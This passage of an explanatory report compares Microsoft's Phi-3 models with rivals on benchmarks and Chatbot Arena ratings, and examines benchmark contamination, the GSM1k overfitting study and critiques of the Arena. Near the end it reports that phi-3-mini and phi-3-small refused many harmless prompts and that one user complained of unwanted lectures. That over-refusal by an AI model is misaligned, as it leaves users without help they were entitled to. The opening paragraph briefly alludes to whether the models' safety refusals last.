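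When it released Phi-3, Microsoft argued that the models added little risk because larger, more advanced models and other open information were already available. That argument depends on how much more harm someone could do with an unrestricted Phi-3 than with the alternatives, not on whether the refusals last. None of these tests measured that difference. The safety training mostly benefits people who use the models as Microsoft shipped them, and even for them Microsoft advised developers to consider adding separate filters for the models' inputs and outputs.

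## Benchmark scores, Chatbot Arena ratings and the contamination question

Microsoft's comparison of phi-3-mini with GPT-3.5 rests mostly on 20 public benchmarks. The company put every model through the same internal software with the same prompts, most of which contained a few worked examples. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives these 2024 results, among others, in percent:

| Benchmark | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 (1106) |
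|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 82.5 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 64.7 | 78.1 |
| HumanEval (Python code) | 58.5 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 64.0 | 58.1 | 73.9 | 67.7 | 82.2 | 85.8 |
| Average of all 20 | 69.7 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

On average, phi-3-mini scored about two points higher than Llama 3 8B, which has twice as many parameters, and three points lower than GPT-3.5. Not all the printed averages are exact; the 20 scores listed for GPT-3.5 average 73.8. Microsoft says it did not tailor the prompts to its own models. It had noticed that putting two hash signs before the question improved phi-3-mini's results on many benchmarks, but it left them out. That was fair, but if such a small change to the prompt makes a noticeable difference, a two-point lead over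 Llama 3 doesn't mean much.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gives answers in two-turn conversations a score out of 10. Phi-3-mini scored 8.38 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.35. GPT-4 is an awkward judge here because, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), it was also the main teacher of the earlier Phi models. The report also warns that a model acting as judge sometimes puts style and fluency ahead of accuracy.

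### Ratings from blind votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains, its operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a single number R and assumes that

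P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

The software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Unlike a plain percentage of wins, these ratings account for the strength of a model's opponents. The site first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which change after every game and can give extra weight to recent games. The Elo ratings varied considerably, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that launched the site. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice as a chess player does, so it makes sense to estimate one fixed strength for each model.

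The following ratings are as of 16 October 2025 and come from the hard-prompts list in *Text Arena* (2025) by LMArena, the site's later operator.

| Model | Rating | Margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 1221 | ±13 | 3,858 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1214 | ±6 | 30,360 |
| Phi-3-medium (4K) | 1208 | ±8 | 6,839 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1206 | ±7 | 19,635 |
| Phi-3-small (8K) | 1183 | ±9 | 5,253 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K), June 2024 update | 1170 | ±11 | 3,172 |
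| Phi-3-mini (4K), original | 1147 | ±9 | 5,949 |
| Phi-3-mini (128K) | 1125 | ±11 | 6,202 |

The original phi-3-mini is rated 67 points below Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena. Leaving ties aside, it should therefore win about 40% of their contests (1 / (1 + 10^(67/400)) ≈ 0.40). That is respectable for a model half the size, but phi-3-mini was slightly ahead on the benchmark average. Phi-3-medium led Llama 3 8B by more than nine points on the benchmarks but is only level with it on Chatbot Arena, where their margins of error overlap.

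A model's Chatbot Arena rating can depend on which list is used. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how Llama 3 70B labelled over a million user prompts by seven criteria, such as whether a prompt requires specialist knowledge or several levels of reasoning. The hard-prompts list uses the roughly 20% of prompts that meet at least six. "Hello" meets none, and a request to solve an integral step by step meets six. Users' votes still determine the ratings on this list.

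Phi-3 did notably better on hard English prompts than on English prompts in general, while Llama 3 8B did significantly worse on the hard ones. The October 2025 list therefore probably understates how far phi-3-mini trailed Llama 3 in ordinary use.

Early ratings fit this. A table on Hugging Face (2024), which doesn't name the Arena list it draws on, gives the long-context phi-3-mini 1053 points on 15 May 2024. GPT-3.5 (version 1106) had 1073, Mixtral 8x7B 1114 and Llama 3 8B 1154. The 101-point gap implies that phi-3-mini would beat Llama 3 8B about 36% of the time. Only gaps can be compared between lists, and on the hard-prompts list the same two models are 89 points apart.

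Phi-3-mini still did well for its size. In *Lmsys Leaderboard Update! Impressive MMLU Scores*, the Hugging Face user saishf praised it as the best small model on the list, ahead of the first chat versions of Gemma and Mistral. In the May 2024 table, it did rank above the 7-billion-parameter versions of those models, with Gemma's at 1043 points and Mistral's at 1014.

### Objections to the Arena

The gap could also reflect faults in the ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result, which is usually partly due to luck. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

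Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models. Retired models are no longer compared with new ones, and the researchers show that this can make Bradley-Terry ratings unreliable.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that private testing gave an advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank as new votes came in. It also promised to mark retired models and to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The programmer Simon Willison thought the Arena's first public replies had avoided the main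 issue, the incentive to submit dozens of versions and keep the luckiest.

Singh and colleagues make a good case against private testing, but it explains little about Phi-3's ratings. If LMArena's estimate is roughly right, private testing would account for only a small part of a 67-point gap, even if Meta had tested 50 versions of Llama 3 8B. Model retirement can't be the main cause either, because Phi-3-mini already trailed by 101 points in May 2024, when both models were only weeks old.

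### Leaked questions and GSM1k

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can inflate the model's scores. People suspected it in Microsoft's models before Phi-3. In a Hacker News thread titled *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the user "modeless" wrote that phi-2 had reportedly been much worse than its scores suggested, and warned against assuming that Phi-3, which followed the same training strategy, would rank high in the Arena because of its benchmark scores. The evidence about phi-2 was secondhand, but the warning about Phi-3 proved sound.

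The best direct test for contamination is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a 2021 collection of school word problems from OpenAI. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people to write similar problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write problems that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, and named the set GSM1k.

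If the new problems were harder, every model would drop for an innocent reason, so the team checked the difficulty in several ways:

- 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may even be slightly easier.
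- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. This check is weak, at least for GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1% of either.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved under two prompts. The standard prompt includes five examples from GSM8k's training set, while the alternative uses examples from elsewhere and slightly different wording. Zhang and colleagues calculated the drops before rounding, and they give no results for phi-3-small.

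| Model | Standard prompt: GSM8k, GSM1k | Drop | Alternative prompt: GSM8k, GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4, 27.4 | 5.1 | 32.1, 27.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6, 50.4 | 6.3 | 55.2, 51.8 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K) | 78.8, 74.8 | 4.0 | 80.7, 80.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128K) | 75.7, 74.6 | 1.1 | 81.8, 78.3 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4K) | 87.4, 85.4 | 2.0 | 90.1, 88.3 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128K) | 86.9, 82.5 | 4.4 | 87.0, 87.6 | −0.5 |
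| Llama 3 8B | 75.2, 69.0 | 6.2 | 77.4, 75.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0, 75.0 | 0.9 | 74.2, 75.9 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Phi and Mistral families systematically overfit GSM8k, meaning that their models score higher on the known test than on new questions of equal difficulty. The pattern is clear for phi-1.5 and phi-2 but weaker and less consistent for Phi-3. The short-context phi-3-mini lost 4.0 points on the new questions under one prompt and 0.7 under the other, while the long-context version showed roughly the opposite pattern. On average, the four Phi-3 models lost 2.9 points under the standard prompt and 1.4 under the alternative, so they probably overfit slightly.

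Under the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B's score dropped more from GSM8k to the new GSM1k problems than any Phi-3 model's did. The short-context phi-3-mini beat it on GSM1k by 5.8 points under one prompt and 4.9 under the other, compared with the 5.1-point lead Microsoft had reported on GSM8k. Leaked GSM8k questions therefore can't explain why phi-3-mini beat Llama 3 8B at arithmetic but lost to it in the Arena. Leaked questions might still have affected results on other benchmarks, such as MMLU, which GSM1k doesn't test.

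Even where models overfit, contamination is probably not the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8k test questions, because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it has seen. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a fine-tuned Mistral model, had one of the largest drops but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models hardly overfit, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8k problems.

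The researchers suggest that developers can cause overfitting even if no benchmark question leaks into the training data. This can happen when they collect training data that resembles a benchmark or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. The researchers also stress that an overfitted model can still reason. Phi-2 solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

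### What Phi-4 adds

Abdin and colleagues write that they improved how they removed test questions from the training data for Phi-4 "compared to previous Phi models", which is some evidence that the earlier process was weaker. The new software discards a training text if it shares a run of 13 words with a test question, apart from some very common phrases. It also checks for a large overlap in seven-word runs.

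In one example, a test question gives the number of oarsmen in a boat and asks for the weight of a new man. A public training set had nearly the same problem but gave the man's weight and asked for the number of oarsmen. The software caught the match because of the shared wording. A version about removal men in a van would probably have got through, and Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably catch rephrased questions. This limitation matters for models trained on so much text written by other models, which may themselves have been trained on the benchmarks.

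The researchers therefore also tested Phi-4 on American school math competitions from November 2024, held after they had collected all the training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models on these 78 questions. The team chose the final model from three candidates after seeing the other two's results, but all three averaged more than 89 points out of 150, so that choice can hardly have inflated the score much. The result is good evidence that training heavily on synthetic data can produce real mathematical skill. It doesn't rule out contamination in Phi-3's scores, because Phi-3 had different training data and a weaker filter.

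Newer contamination research also leaves open whether Phi-3 was trained on benchmark questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how many test questions from 20 benchmarks four recent base models could reproduce, but none of the four is a Phi model. Its method might reveal leaks in Phi-3, though finding no matches would not prove that the training data contained no test questions.

### Other explanations for the gap

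Phi-3's training data could resemble the benchmarks without containing any of their questions. Abdin and colleagues say that question-and-answer data contributed significantly to mathematical reasoning and academic performance in earlier Phi models. A model trained on thousands of school word problems will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, and its scores will reflect skill rather than memorised answers. But GSM1k can't show whether that skill carries over to other tasks, because it was designed to be as similar to GSM8k as possible.

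Many Arena users want things like a story or an email that follows their instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, phi-3-medium scored 57.9, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, a newer model of the same size, scored 78.7. On MMLU they were only two points apart. Qwen also led by 31 points on the competition problems in MATH, so Phi-3's weaknesses weren't limited to chat. Still, Abdin and colleagues describe instruction-following as a weakness of Phi-4 too, and trace it partly to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning.

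Training on Arena-style prompts seems to help a good deal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to real votes.

Limited factual knowledge is at best a partial explanation for phi-3-mini's Arena rating. The model scored 64.0 on TriviaQA, far below Mixtral's 82.2, and this may well have lost it votes against Mixtral. But Llama 3 8B scored only 67.7, so factual knowledge is a weaker explanation for the rating gap between those two models. Phi-3-small also did worse than phi-3-mini on TriviaQA but has a clearly higher Arena rating. The phi-3 models' weakness on TriviaQA seems to come partly from the training recipe. A 13-billion-parameter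 model that Microsoft trained entirely on synthetic data matched or beat phi-3-medium on the other benchmarks reported but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA.

Language probably matters too. Microsoft's supervised fine-tuning mix started with English-only examples, while Arena users write in many languages. On a multilingual version of MMLU, phi-3-mini averaged 47.3, and Phi-3.5-mini, which was trained on more multilingual text, averaged 55.4. But Phi-3's standing also differed between ordinary and hard English prompts, so the type of prompt matters as well.

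Models lose votes in Chatbot Arena when they refuse to answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) estimated that Google's PaLM 2 had lost 20.9% of its contests because of refusals. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-3-mini refused far more harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B. In *Lmsys Chat Arena*, one Hugging Face user who admired the model blamed its low standing on unwanted additions and lectures, including one in reply to a question about a slang expression. However, phi-3-small refused even more harmless prompts than phi-3-mini and still has the higher rating, so refusals can't be the deciding factor on hard prompts.

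Llama 3 may also have had an unusually appealing style. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* found that the 70-billion-parameter version was friendlier and more excited than its rivals, and slightly more so in the contests it won. If the 8-billion-parameter version is similar, some of its lead over phi-3-mini is due to tone. Tone may not explain the whole lead, though, because GPT-3.5 is about level with Llama 3 8B on the hard-prompts list and is also well ahead of phi-3-mini.

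The June 2024 update of phi-3-mini scored 23 points higher than the original on Chatbot Arena, closing about a third of the gap to Llama 3 8B. Microsoft released the update about two months after the original, so it probably changed the post-training without redoing the expensive pre-training. If so, a fair part of what voters disliked was the way phi-3-mini answered, which Microsoft could improve without making the model larger.
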